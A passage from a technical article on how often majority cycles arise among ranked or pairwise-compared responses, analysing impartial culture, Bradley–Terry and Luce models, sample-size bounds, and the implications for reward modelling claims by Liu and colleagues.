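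The actual probabilities are far higher. For odd numbers of raters from five up, the largest possible c is the probability for five raters, 5/144 or about 3.5%, because the probability rises from there. If even numbers are included, c cannot exceed the probability for six raters, 5/2592 or about 0.2%. Both figures are for one direction of the cycle, so the probability of a cycle in either direction is twice as high. The lemma starts at five because four raters cannot produce a cyclic triple, and Liu and colleagues treat three raters separately, using the exact value of 1/18.

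### When the votes themselves are nearly tied

Full rankings make cycles rarer than separate comparisons do, but not when the sampled votes are nearly tied on every pair. In *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections*, Hązła, Mossel and colleagues (2018) consider an odd number n of raters under the impartial culture. They prove that if no lead exceeds d votes, and d is small compared with √n, every pattern of wins becomes equally likely as n grows. Three responses have eight patterns, two of them cycles, so the probability of a cycle returns to 1/4.

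This is partly because the cloud of likely results, though flattened overall, has almost constant density very close to its centre, where the density peaks. Restricting every lead to at most d votes keeps only a small cube around the centre. The eight regions divide this cube equally, so they are almost equally likely. The flattening begins to matter farther out, so the error in the theorem is at most a constant times d²/n, plus a term that vanishes as n grows.

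With small panels, the share of cycles is still well below this limit. With three raters, 102 of the 216 possible sets of rankings split every pair 2 to 1, and 12 of those 102 (11.8%) produce cycles. With five raters, 2,220 sets split every pair 3 to 2, and 360 of them (16.2%) produce cycles. With 101 raters and a one-vote lead on every pair, the share is about 24%.

Hązła and colleagues note that the result still holds if all but one of the pairs are close, which for three responses means two near ties. Two leads close to zero carry almost no information about the third, so either response in the third pair is equally likely to be ahead. If one particular pair is nearly tied and nothing is known about the other two, the same normal approximation gives a cycle probability of 1/6, about halfway between 8.77% and 25%.

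The theorem's condition is a near tie in the votes on every pair. This is uncommon in a large sample even though all the pairs are tied in the population, because the leads among n raters are usually comparable to √n. Among panels of 101 raters, only about one in 200 has a one-vote lead on all three pairs. Hązła and colleagues suggest that close elections may occur more often in practice than the model implies. If the leads in a table of win rates are all very small, the theorem means that 8.77% is the wrong benchmark, because it is an average over panels that mostly had larger leads.

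### Tied populations that are not uniform

The 8.77% figure applies to the impartial culture, not to ties in general. If half of a population ranks the responses ABC and the other half ranks them CBA, all three pairs are tied. But an odd number of raters drawn from that population can never produce a cycle, because the ranking held by the majority of them decides every comparison.

Three responses are tied on every pair exactly when each ranking is as common as its reverse. Among these tied populations, the limiting probability of a cycle is highest under the impartial culture, where the three pairs of opposite rankings are equally common. Every ranking agrees with one or two of the cycle's statements, so the three correlations between the statements always add up to −1. The limiting cycle probability is 1/4 plus 1/(2π) times the sum of their arcsines, and for a fixed total of −1 this sum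 is largest when all three correlations are −1/3. *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, by Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, tabulates the limiting chance of a winner among three candidates for arbitrary ranking probabilities.

*On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) shows that some populations have a lower chance of a Condorcet winner than the impartial culture, contrary to what some writers had suggested, and finds the true minimum for every number of alternatives and every odd number of voters. The impartial culture is a worst case only for cycles caused by noise alone. A population divided equally among Condorcet's three rankings, for instance, has a real cycle, so a large enough sample from it will almost certainly have no winner.

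### The figure of about 6%

Liu and colleagues also report that about 6% of possible preference distributions over three responses are cyclic. This is close to the 1/18 for three raters, but it measures how often a population's actual majority preferences form a cycle. They describe a population by the shares of its members who hold each of the six rankings, and draw these shares at random so that every combination is equally likely. They compute majorities from the whole population rather than from a sample of raters, so none of the cycles come from sampling error.

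The exact probability of a cycle is 1/16, or 6.25%. Wilson and Pritchard derive it as a ratio of volumes in *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) and credit the result to earlier work by William Gehrlein. (IAC stands for impartial anonymous culture, the usual name for this way of drawing a population.) The combinations of shares in which a given response beats both others fill a volume of 1/384, and all possible combinations fill 1/120, so each response is the Condorcet winner with probability 120/384, or 5/16. The three responses together account for 15/16, which leaves 1/16 for cycles.

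If three raters come from a population drawn in this way, the probability of a cycle in their rankings is even lower, at 3.6%. The three rankings can form 56 combinations if the order of the raters is ignored. All 56 are equally likely, and two are cyclic. Some of these cycles are spurious and others reflect a cyclic population. As the panel grows, the probability of a cycle rises toward 6.25% and the spurious share of cycles falls toward zero, because a population drawn at random almost never has an exact tie.

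The 6.25% figure is calculated by assuming that every possible division of opinion is equally likely, and the 8.77% figure by assuming that opinion is perfectly balanced, so neither estimates how often real people's preferences cycle. Unlike a real cycle, a cycle among tied responses will eventually disappear as more rankings come in and the leads change sign, though other cycles will appear.

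## Responses that truly differ: margins against sample size

Suppose now that the population has a definite order, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and A to C. Raters make k separate comparisons of each pair, with k odd so that no vote is tied.

As with single verdicts, a cycle requires a wrong majority either on A–C alone or on both A–B and B–C but not A–C. Every other combination gives an order. A single wrong majority between neighbours merely swaps them, and three wrong majorities give C, B, A, which is upside down but perfectly consistent. If e(AB), e(BC) and e(AC) are the probabilities of a wrong majority on each pair, the probability of a cycle is

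[1 − e(AB)] × [1 − e(BC)] × e(AC) + e(AB) × e(BC) × [1 − e(AC)].

### How fast the errors disappear

Singh and de Raaij prove Condorcet's jury theorem: if each voter independently picks the better of two options with a probability above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as voters are added. Their proof uses the law of large numbers, which doesn't show how quickly that probability approaches 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives a rate, and for two options it takes only a few lines to derive.

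Let each comparison be right with probability p = 1/2 + m, where m is the margin, and let L be the number of right verdicts minus the number of wrong ones. The majority is wrong when L is negative. For any number t above 1, the quantity t^(−L) is then greater than 1, and it is never negative, so the probability of a wrong majority cannot exceed the average of t^(−L). Because the comparisons are independent, this average is

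[p/t + (1 − p)t]^k.

Setting t to the square root of p/(1 − p) makes the two terms in the bracket equal, and the bracket becomes 2√[p(1 − p)], or √(1 − 4m²). Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x),

probability of a wrong majority ≤ (1 − 4m²)^(k/2) ≤ exp(−2km²).

Applying this to both ways of making a cycle gives

probability of a cycle ≤ exp(−2k m(AC)²) + exp(−2k [m(AB)² + m(BC)²]).

With fixed margins, the probability of a cycle therefore falls exponentially as the number of comparisons grows. The last term assumes that separate comparisons are independent. For full rankings, a safe version of that term keeps only the larger of m(AB) and m(BC).

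*When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) uses the same inequality for voters whose rankings follow the Mallows model. It proves that the number of rankings needed for the pairwise majorities to recover the whole true order grows only logarithmically with the number of alternatives, and that no voting rule can do better than logarithmic growth. The exponent in the paper's Hoeffding step is four times too large. For 401 votes that are each right with probability 0.55, it would cap the chance of a wrong majority at 0.07%, when the actual chance is 2.2%. This error does not affect the theorem, which concerns the rate of growth and not the constant.

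### A worked example

The Bradley–Terry preferences used earlier for single comparisons were 0.55 for A over B, 0.55 for B over C and 0.599 for A over C. For the same preferences, binomial probabilities give the exact results for larger samples.

| Comparisons per pair | Cycle | Wrong order, no cycle | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3% | 57.6% | 18.1% |
| 25 | 15.4% | 44.0% | 40.6% |
| 101 | 4.0% | 26.4% | 69.6% |
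| 401 | 0.05% | 4.4% | 95.6% |

The Hoeffding bound is loose at these sample sizes. It gives 50% for 101 comparisons and 1.9% for 401, so it indicates how quickly the probability falls but is a poor estimate of its value.

As the number of comparisons per pair grows, cycles disappear much sooner than wrong orders do. With 25 comparisons per pair, slightly more than half of the cycle-free samples have the responses in the wrong order. With 101, only one sample in 25 contains a cycle, but more than a quarter of the samples without one have the wrong order. A team that finds no cycles in its data and trusts the resulting order could easily be wrong. Nearly all of the wrong orders at 101 comparisons have just two neighbouring responses swapped, and in about half of those the wrong response comes first.

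Real electorates follow the same pattern. In the resampling experiment of Regenwetter and colleagues, fewer than 1% of samples of 20 from the American survey of 1996 contained a cycle, yet only 58% gave the survey's order of Clinton, Dole and Perot. In the German survey of 1976, a margin of only 0.01 separated the two largest parties. Samples of 2,000 voters essentially never produced a cycle, but 19% put these two parties in the wrong order. The margin alone explains this figure, since a majority of 2,000 votes with a margin of 0.01 is wrong about 19% of the time. Tsetlin and Regenwetter (2003), in *On the probabilities of correct or incorrect majority preference relations*, argue that unknowingly basing decisions on an incorrect majority order may harm a society far more than cycles do.

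For single comparisons under Bradley–Terry, both directions of a cycle are equally likely, but this is no longer true in the worked example. With 101 comparisons per pair, 60% of the cycles come from two wrong majorities between neighbours, and with 401 comparisons 94% do. As the sample grows, two wrong majorities on small margins become more likely than one on a large margin, because the margin between A and C is roughly the sum of the other two margins, and the square of a sum is larger than the sum of the squares.

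How quickly cycles become rare as comparisons are added depends heavily on the A–C pair. In Condorcet's own model, raters get every comparison right with the same probability. The cycle probability is p(1 − p), as for single verdicts, but p is now the chance that the majority is right about a pair. If raters are right 55% of the time on all three pairs, the cycle probability is 13% at 101 comparisons and 2.2% at 401, against 4.0% and 0.05% under Bradley–Terry. Neighbouring responses are equally hard to tell apart in both models, but in Condorcet's a single comparison of the best and worst responses is as likely to be wrong as any other.

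Full rankings again produce fewer cycles. For rankings from the Luce model with the same pairwise preferences, a normal approximation gives a cycle rate of roughly 5% with 25 raters and 1.3% with 101.

### Margins that shrink as the data grow

The decay assumes that the margins stay put while k increases. If they shrink in proportion to 1/√k, the extra comparisons only just keep pace. The lead on a pair with margin m averages 2mk votes, and its standard deviation is close to √k when the margin is small. The ratio of the two is 2m√k, and it determines the chance of a wrong majority. Let the margins on A–B, B–C and A–C be x/√k, y/√k and z/√k, and let Φ(u) be the probability that a standard normal quantity is below u. As k grows, the probability of a cycle approaches

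Φ(2x) Φ(2y) Φ(−2z) + Φ(−2x) Φ(−2y) Φ(2z),

which is a positive constant for any fixed x, y and z. With all three at zero, it is the one quarter found for tied responses.

In the table, a margin of 0.05 is 0.25/√k for 25 comparisons, about 0.5/√k for 101 and about 1/√k for 401. For evenly spaced scores, the limiting probabilities of a cycle at these three multiples of 1/√k are 15.6%, 4.1% and 0.05%, nearly the same as in the table. So a team with 10,000 comparisons per pair and neighbouring margins of 0.0025 has the same 15.6% chance of a cycle as a team with 25 comparisons per pair and margins of 0.05.

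The upper bound shows when a cycle can keep a constant probability in ever larger samples. Either the A–C margin must stay within a fixed multiple of 1/√k, or the A–B and B–C margins must both do so. Under Bradley–Terry the A–C margin is the largest of the three, and it is small if the other two are, so both conditions amount to the same thing. For three responses that follow Bradley–Terry, a constant probability of a cycle therefore requires one of these:

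- all three pairs are exactly tied;
- all three margins shrink at least as fast as a constant times 1/√k;
- the number of comparisons per pair stays fixed.

Results that seem to imply cycles under well-behaved preferences meet one of these conditions. For example, the Luce-model theorem of Liu and colleagues fixes the number of raters, and its constants depend on that number, so it doesn't conflict with the decay shown here. They obtain constants that hold for any number of raters only under the impartial culture.

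### When one near tie is enough

Outside Bradley–Terry, the best and worst responses can be nearly tied even though raters clearly prefer A to B and B to C. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, give an example with a small positive number ε:

| Ranking | Share of population |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/2 + 2ε |
| C, A, B | 1/4 − ε |
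| B, C, A | 1/4 − ε |

A is preferred to B with probability 3/4 + ε, and so is B to C, but A is preferred to C with probability only 1/2 + 2ε. When ε is tiny, an odd sample of full rankings puts C ahead of A almost half the time, while the other two majorities are nearly always right in a sample of any size. The probability of a cycle is then close to one half. (With ε at zero, this is the population that gave the 5/16 maximum for single verdicts.)

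Tsetlin and colleagues write that, for any fixed sample size, some population brings the probability of a cycle arbitrarily close to one half. This is too strong for very small samples, since three raters from this population form a cycle with probability at most 3/16. With 25 raters, the probability can reach 49%.

The population has a proper order whenever ε is positive, so the chance of a cycle falls toward zero as raters are added. If ε is 0.01, the A–C margin is 0.02, and the chance of a cycle is still about 21% with 401 raters but about 2% with 2,500.

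This example limits the scope of the same paper's main theorem. Under the theorem's assumptions, no population gives a higher probability of a cycle than the impartial culture's 8.77% in the limit of an infinitely large sample. The assumptions are that voters are drawn independently from one population, that each ranks three options, possibly with ties, and that the population's weak majority preference, in which a tie counts as a preference both ways, is transitive.

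The proof first shows that the limit is zero unless all three pairs are tied. If a majority of the population prefers A to B, transitivity requires another strict majority, either for A over C or for C over B. If the majority is for A over C, one direction of the cycle occurs only if the sample ranks C above A, and the other only if it ranks B above A. Both are errors on a pair that isn't tied, so both become arbitrarily rare as the sample grows. The argument for C over B is similar. Among the remaining populations, in which every pair is tied, the impartial culture maximizes the limit. The earlier comparison of tied populations established this for strict rankings, and Tsetlin and colleagues extend it to voters who are indifferent between some options.

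The assumption of weak transitivity rules out ε = 0 in the example. With ε = 0, A would beat B and B would beat C, but A and C would be tied, and the cycle probability would approach one half as the sample grew.

Tsetlin and colleagues were partly responding to a 1995 study in which Jones and colleagues simulated voters with ties in their rankings. With 1,000,001 voters and three candidates, cycles occurred 5.6% of the time, compared with 8.8% for strict rankings, and Jones and colleagues took this as evidence that their voters were more realistic. But in large samples, any departure from the impartial culture lowers the figure unless it makes the population itself intransitive or only adds voters who are indifferent between all three options. So the lower figure is weak evidence that any particular departure is realistic.

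### How slight a departure can be

*Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles* (List, 2001) shows that even a very small departure from the impartial culture completely changes the limiting probability of a cycle. The result applies to three options and an odd number of voters who independently draw strict rankings from the same distribution.

His argument begins with a test for cycles that he credits to Nicholas Miller. A ranking and its reverse cancel out in every pairwise comparison, so only the surplus of one over the other matters. For three options, the surpluses are those of ABC over CBA, BCA over ACB, and CAB over BAC. The majorities form a cycle exactly when these surpluses are all positive or all negative and none is as large in absolute value as the other two combined.

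List applies this test to the population's ranking probabilities. If they fail it by a clear margin, the chance of a cycle in the sample tends to zero as the number of voters grows. If they pass it, the population itself has a cycle and the chance tends to one. The impartial culture is exactly on the boundary, with all three surpluses at zero, and List calls it "a rather unstable limiting case".

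In one of his examples, a small share ε of the population moves from the ranking CAB to ABC, while the other four rankings keep their share of one sixth. A and B remain tied, but both now beat C with a margin of ε. This is enough to eliminate cycles in the limit, because in any cycle C must beat A or B.

List describes convergence to zero as the more typical case, since its conditions are less demanding and real cycles seem to be rare. If very small departures are equally likely in all directions, 8.77% of them produce a cyclic population and the rest an acyclic one. Sampling from the impartial culture gives the same figure because sampling error there also has no favoured direction.

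"However slight" applies only when the departure stays fixed as the number of voters grows without limit. If ε is 0.001, a panel of 1,001 raters will cycle almost as often as one drawn from the impartial culture, and cycles become rare only with on the order of a million raters. List's result is consistent with the persistence of cycles in the 1/√k window because his result holds the margin fixed, while in that window the margin shrinks as k grows.

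### Raters with different tendencies

So far, every rater has been drawn from the same population. Xia drops this assumption in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020). Using a method from the study of algorithms, Xia lets an adversary choose each rater's probability distribution over rankings from a permitted set, then draws each rater's ranking independently. Xia asks how likely a cycle is under the worst assignment of distributions.

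If no permitted distribution or mixture of them has a majority cycle, even when ties can count in either direction, the probability of a cycle falls exponentially with the number of raters. If some mixture does have such a cycle, the adversary can keep the probability above a positive constant for infinitely many panel sizes.

A population of raters can have cyclic preferences even if each rater's own preferences are transitive. Suppose a third of the raters follow a Luce model with weights 9, 3 and 1 for A, B and C. Another third assign the same weights to B, C and A, and the rest assign them to C, A and B. The average preference for A over B is (0.75 + 0.10 + 0.75)/3, or 0.533. By symmetry, the preferences for B over C and C over A are the same, so the population has a cycle. If instead every rater gives A at least 1.2 times the weight of B, and B at least 1.2 times the weight of C, any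 mixture of these raters also ranks A over B over C. The probability of a cycle in the sample then falls exponentially as the sample grows, provided the weights are also bounded.

Xia's theorem covers full rankings of a fixed number of alternatives. It requires every distribution in the set to give every ranking at least some minimum positive probability, and the set to be closed, meaning that it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its distributions. Closure rules out a third outcome between exponential decay and persistence. For example, a closed set with margins of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on must also contain the tie they approach, so it falls under persistence.

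Xia takes the result as reassurance that the paradox may not be a big concern in some natural settings. That seems fair when raters share a clear tendency, but the exponential rate depends on how far the permitted set is from a tie, and the theorem gives no figure for a particular panel. The example with one near tie belongs to the theorem's reassuring case once ε is fixed and the three missing rankings get a small share, yet it can still produce cycles in almost half of all panels of 25. A model that treats all responses alike, so that any tendency is also allowed with the responses relabelled, belongs to the other case because its mixtures include the impartial culture.

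### How many comparisons make cycles rare

Suppose three responses have evenly spaced Bradley–Terry scores, with margin m between neighbours. Under the normal approximation, the probability of a cycle falls to 5% at about 0.22/m² comparisons per pair and to 1% at about 0.47/m². Getting the whole order right 95% of the time takes about 0.96/m² comparisons per pair.

| Margin between neighbours | Cycles below 5% | Cycles below 1% | Correct order 95% of the time |
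|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 45 | 95 |
| 0.05 | 90 | 190 | 380 |
| 0.02 | 550 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 0.01 | 2,200 | 4,700 | 9,500 |

(The entries are approximate numbers of separate comparisons on each pair.)

Halving the margin quadruples the number of comparisons needed. At every margin, getting an accurate order takes about four times as many comparisons as getting the cycle rate below 5%.

Guarantees that don't assume Bradley–Terry require larger samples. Tsetlin and colleagues calculate that if every pair has a margin of at least 0.05, 951 voters are enough to avoid a cycle among three candidates with probability at least 99.7%. Their calculation keeps the chance of a wrong majority on each pair below one in a thousand, so the full order is also likely to be correct. In the worked example, 951 separate comparisons per pair would give a cycle probability of about one in a million.

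### Whether near ties are common enough to matter

What counts as a near tie depends on the number of comparisons. With nine comparisons per pair, cycles appear 5% of the time even when raters prefer each response to the one ranked just below it by 65 to 35. With 101 comparisons, the margin has to be below about 0.05 for cycles to be that common, and with 2,500 it has to be below about 0.01. Many preference datasets have only one to four verdicts per pair, so most ordinary differences in quality count as near ties.

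The best data on margins come from comparisons between whole models. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two language models' answers. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, 17.6% had a margin of 0.10 or less. The share was 14.2% in a dataset of image comparisons and 41% on a platform for comparing code.

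A margin of 0.10 is small for detecting that one model is better. Under Lee's rule, a test with 90% power needs about 2.63/m² votes, where m is the margin, or 263 votes at a margin of 0.10. But that margin is not small enough to make cycles likely. With 200 comparisons per pair, neighbouring margins would have to be about 0.03 for the cycle probability to reach 5%, and 90% of the well-sampled Arena pairs had margins above 0.08. Once every pair has enough votes to pass Lee's test reliably, the probability of a spurious cycle under Bradley–Terry is below one in a million.

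The well-sampled pairs may make models look easier to separate than they are. Lee notes that pairs with a clear difference tend to attract more votes, so close pairs may be missing from this group. The models people care about most are also close together. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first on Chatbot Arena. They chose the votes that most affected the ranking, so the result doesn't measure ordinary sampling error, but it does show how small the lead was. Under Bradley–Terry, a close race between two models isn't enough for a cycle unless a third model is close to both. In the German survey, two near-tied parties often changed places, but the third was too far behind to complete a cycle.

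Margins between models are also averages over many prompts, so they are a poor guide to the margins among three answers to one prompt. There is less evidence about those. In its repeat test, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found raters' "slightly better" choices so inconsistent that it tested its models only on the "much better" ones. We would expect this inconsistency if many pairs of single responses are nearly tied, at least for an individual rater. The filtered test set therefore contains fewer close pairs than the raters saw.

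*TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which designers rank AI-generated graphic designs, gives a more direct indication. If the designers' rankings were uniformly random, 21.1% of cases would contain a cycle. The researchers measured the cycle rate in 80 cases for each of nine criteria, such as typography and visual hierarchy. All nine rates were at or below 21.1%, and four were significantly below it. The researchers infer that the designers share a weak order, blurred by each designer's own noise. Rankings on the other five criteria could not be distinguished from random, but they may still reflect a real order, since with 80 cases the test would usually miss a true cycle rate of 15%. On those criteria, the designs may differ by margins so small that a panel of that size produces cycles almost as often as it would if the designs were tied.

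## From three responses to several

Each added response creates many new triples. Four responses contain 4 triples, six contain 20 and ten contain 120, and there is a Condorcet cycle if any one of them is cyclic. The average number of cyclic triples is easy to find, because averages add even when triples overlap. If three raters rank six tied responses, each triple is cyclic with probability 1/18, so the average is 20/18, or about 1.1. The chance of at least one cycle is harder to calculate, because triples that share responses are not independent. Cyclic triples often occur together, because any four responses that form a cycle contain exactly two of them.

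### A lower bound from disjoint triples

Liu and colleagues avoid the overlap by ignoring most of the triples. They take the n responses three at a time, in order, which gives ⌊n/3⌋ triples (n/3 rounded down) with no responses in common.

These triples are independent under the impartial culture. One way to draw a uniformly random ranking is to give every response its own random number between 0 and 1 and sort the numbers. A rater's order within the first triple then depends only on the first three numbers, and the order within the second triple only on the next three. Since all the numbers are independent, so are the events that the different triples are cyclic. With three raters, each triple avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, and therefore

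probability of a cycle ≥ 1 − (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋.

This is the three-rater case of their Theorem 2.2, which states that for three or more raters the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that don't depend on the number of raters. For five or more raters, the proof replaces 1/18 with the constant from their Lemma C.1. But among odd panels of at least three raters, panels of three produce the fewest cycles in a tied triple, so the bound with 17/18 holds for all such panels.

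The case of four raters requires a different argument because they can't produce a cyclic triple. Liu and colleagues use disjoint groups of four responses instead. A cycle through all four responses requires three votes for each of its four majorities, twelve in total, and each ranking can supply at most three. The four rankings must therefore be ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, or the equivalent for another of the six possible cycles. A group forms such a cycle with probability 1/2304, so the bound is 1 − (2303/2304)^⌊n/4⌋, which reaches one half only at about 6,400 responses.

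The bound is very loose even for three raters. The next table compares it with the actual probability for tied responses and the probability for separate comparisons.

| Responses | Lower bound, three rankings | Actual probability, three rankings | Separate comparisons, odd number per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 25% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 17.0% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 32.6% | 88.3% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 48.9% | 97.8% |
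| 9 | 15.8% | at least 52% | over 99.9% |
| 12 | 20.4% | at least 74% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 43.5% | at least 96% | over 99.9% |

Pandit and Cutrone (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, simulated 10,000 sets of rankings for five responses and another 10,000 for six. Three raters who rank six tied responses produce a cycle about half the time, but the bound doesn't reach that rate until there are 36 responses. The bound is loose mostly because its proof leaves out most triples, using only 2 of the 20 when there are six responses.

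Larger groups give a much tighter bound. Two disjoint groups of six are independent for the same reason as two disjoint triples, so the probability that neither has a cycle is 0.511², or 26%. Twelve responses therefore have a cycle at least 74% of the time. The other two "at least" entries come from the same calculation, using one group of six and one triple for 9 responses, and five groups of six for 30.

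### How much full rankings slow the growth

With separate comparisons of tied responses, every pattern of majorities is equally likely. There are 2^(n(n−1)/2) patterns, of which n! are rankings, so the probability of avoiding a cycle is

n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2).

For six responses, the formula for independent pairs gives a 2.2% chance of a transitive majority, against 51% when three raters each rank all six. Less than half of this gap is due to the small panel, since about 31% of the results for six responses were transitive in Pandit and Cutrone's simulations with 10,000 raters. *A statistical mechanics model for the emergence of consensus* also finds that the formula greatly underestimates the chance of a transitive majority for large panels. Each rater's own ranking is consistent, which makes the group's result more likely to be consistent too.

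(Pandit and Cutrone count some ties as violations of transitivity, which inflates their figures for even panels. For three responses they report 30.7% with four raters, who cannot produce a cycle at all. With 10,000 raters ties are rare, and their 9.2% for three responses is close to the true limit.)

As responses are added, the advantage of full rankings over independent pairs shrinks but never disappears. Hazła and colleagues cite an estimate that, with very many raters, the chance of a fully transitive result among n responses falls like e^(−cn^(5/3)), where c stays between two positive constants. For independent pairs, the exponent grows with n² instead. Hazła and colleagues' near-tie theorem also covers more than three responses, so the formula for independent pairs applies to full rankings when every pair is nearly tied in the sampled votes.

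A small panel also limits which pairs can take part in a cycle. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) point out in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* that with three raters, every pair in a cyclic triple must split 2 to 1. The three majorities need at least six votes, and three rankings supply at most six because each can agree with only two of the majorities. A unanimous pair therefore can't be part of a cyclic triple, and three raters are unanimous on a quarter of tied pairs. Three raters can still produce every possible pattern of majorities among up to seven responses, and the smallest pattern they can't produce has eight.

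### Unequal weights

Theorem 2.3 of Liu and colleagues extends the result to the Luce ranking model. The theorem assumes that every weight lies between two positive numbers A and B, and its proof again starts with one triple.

The probability of any ranking of three responses is the product of two factors. The first is the top response's weight divided by the sum of all three weights, which is at least A/(3B). The second is the next response's weight divided by the sum of the remaining two, which is at least A/(2B). Every ranking therefore has probability at least A²/(6B²).

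Now take m raters and choose one way for them to form a cycle. It is enough that each of them holds one of Condorcet's three rankings and that fewer than half hold any one of the three. Five raters can divide 2, 2 and 1, for example. Such a division exists for every m from three up except four. Since the raters are independent, the probability that each of them holds the ranking assigned to them is at least

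(A² / 6B²)^m.

Disjoint triples are still independent, this time because the Luce model gives each response its own exponential waiting time. Multiplying over the triples gives

probability of a cycle ≥ 1 − [1 − (A²/6B²)^m]^⌊n/3⌋.

For any fixed m, A and B, this approaches 1 as n grows. (Four raters again need groups of four, with (A³/24B³)⁴ as the probability for one group.)

The bound is correct but extremely weak, because it shrinks exponentially as raters are added. With equal weights and five raters, it includes only one of the 7,776 possible sets of rankings, although 540 of them produce a cycle. The next table shows how many equally weighted responses are needed to guarantee a 63% chance of a cycle, first using the probability from the proof and then using the exact probability for a triple.

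| Raters | Responses needed, probability from the proof | Responses needed, exact probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 650 | 54 |
| 5 | 23,000 | 42 |
| 7 | 840,000 | 39 |
| 101 | about 10^79 | 33 |

The two columns move in opposite directions because larger panels of tied raters produce more cycles, while the proof guarantees fewer. Unequal weights weaken the guarantee further. If B is twice A, the proof needs about 24 million responses for five raters.

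The constants must depend on the number of raters. For any fixed set of responses with distinct weights, adding raters drives the probability of a cycle to zero, whereas constants that worked for every panel size would keep that probability above a fixed positive number once n was large enough.

But the number of responses needed grows only like the square root of the number of raters, not exponentially. With the logarithms of the weights as scores, about √m × ln(B/A) intervals of width 1/√m cover the range of scores. The responses in each interval can be grouped into disjoint triples, with at most two left over. Three responses in the same interval have margins of at most about 1/(4√m), which is too small for m raters to resolve reliably. For a large odd panel, the normal approximation gives each such triple at least a 7% chance of being cyclic.

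Suppose 101 raters rank 100 responses, and no weight is more than three times another. Twelve intervals are enough, so at most 24 responses are left over and the rest form at least 26 disjoint triples. The probability of a cycle is then at least about 85%. For the same panel, the proof of Theorem 2.3 gives each triple a probability of only about 10^(−175).

### Whose preferences cycle

A cycle is therefore likely in ordinary panels, even when the population the raters come from has none. If the 100 scores in the last example are evenly spaced, only about 50.3% of the population prefers each response to the next. It would take on the order of 100,000 raters to make cycles rare.

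When there are fewer responses, cycles disappear with fewer raters. For ten responses with evenly spaced scores, where the best has three times the weight of the worst, the smallest margin is 0.030. With 5,000 raters, the chance that at least one of the 45 majorities is wrong is below 0.1%. So the probability of a cycle tends to 1 as responses are added to a fixed panel of raters, and to 0 as raters are added to a fixed set of responses with distinct weights.

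Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot capture human preferences, and they therefore argue for Nash learning, which works directly from pairwise preferences.

Theorem 2.3 supports that conclusion only for the panel itself, since the population preferences have the Bradley–Terry form, which Liu and colleagues observe is free of cycles. Theorem 2.2 has a similar problem. By their definition, a reward model captures a preference if it gives the higher score to whichever response a majority prefers. Under the impartial culture, any set of scores meets that definition because every pair is tied in the population.

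Liu and colleagues defend their setting by noting that the number of raters is finite in practice, while a language model can generate an unlimited number of responses. Cycles in the data are therefore realistic to expect, but they don't imply cycles in the population. Liu and colleagues also caution that raters typically rank only a few responses. For four to six responses, the simulated and exact probabilities are far more informative than either theorem.

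### A cycle can leave a winner

A set of responses can contain both a cycle and a Condorcet winner. For example, if three raters rank four responses DABC, DBCA and DCAB, then A, B and C form a cycle, but D beats all three.

But when no pair is tied, the absence of a winner always means there is a cycle, because every response loses to at least one other. If we start at any response and keep moving to one that beats it, we must eventually return to a response we have already visited, since there are only finitely many, and this completes a cycle.

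For three raters and four tied responses, we can calculate exactly how often each outcome occurs. There are four possible outcomes: a complete ranking, a cyclic triple with the fourth response above it, a cyclic triple with the fourth response below it, or a cycle through all four.

For a particular cycle through all four responses to occur, at least two of the three raters must agree with each of its four pairwise preferences, which requires at least eight votes in total. Each rater's ranking can agree with at most three of the four preferences. Either all three raters agree with three preferences, which can happen in 24 ways, or two raters agree with three and the other agrees with two, which can happen in 96 ways. Together, these make up 120 of the 13,824 possible sets of rankings. There are six such cycles and no two can occur together, so the probability of a cycle through all four responses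 is 720/13,824, or 5/96.

The remaining probabilities follow from the average number of cyclic triples, which is 4/18 because there are four triples, each cyclic with probability 1/18. A cycle through all four responses contains two cyclic triples, and each of the other two cyclic cases contains one. Those two cases are equally likely, because reversing every ranking turns one into the other. Each therefore has probability 17/288.

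| Result for three raters and four tied responses | Probability |
|---|---|
| Complete ranking | 83.0% |
| Cyclic triple, fourth response beats all three | 5.9% |
| Cyclic triple, fourth response loses to all three | 5.9% |
| Cycle through all four | 5.2% |

The probability of a cycle is 17.0%, but the probability of having no winner is 11.1%, because in about a third of the cases with a cycle, one response still beats all the others. The same calculation shows that for any odd panel and four tied responses, the chance of no winner is exactly twice the chance that a given triple is cyclic. With very many raters, the chance of no winner is 17.5%.

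The gap between the two probabilities widens considerably with more responses. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* established the exact rate at which the chance of a winner falls for tied responses and a fixed odd panel, and Pittel (2025) restates it in *On Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner*. For three raters and n responses, the chance of a winner is approximately C/√n, where C is an integral equal to π^(3/2)/2, or about 2.78. Including the next term, −2/n, gives about 44% for 30 responses, 26% for 100 and 9% for 1,000. So when three raters rank 30 tied responses, a cycle is almost certain, but there is still a winner nearly half the time.

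More raters make a winner less likely here. With n responses and an odd number m of raters, the chance of a winner shrinks like n^(−(m−1)/(m+1)). The exponent is −1/2 for three raters and −2/3 for five, and it approaches −1 for large panels. With very many raters, Hazła and colleagues put the chance of a winner at 51.1% for ten responses and 25.5% for 27. Pittel proves that when both numbers grow, the chance tends to zero if the number of raters grows much faster than n⁴.

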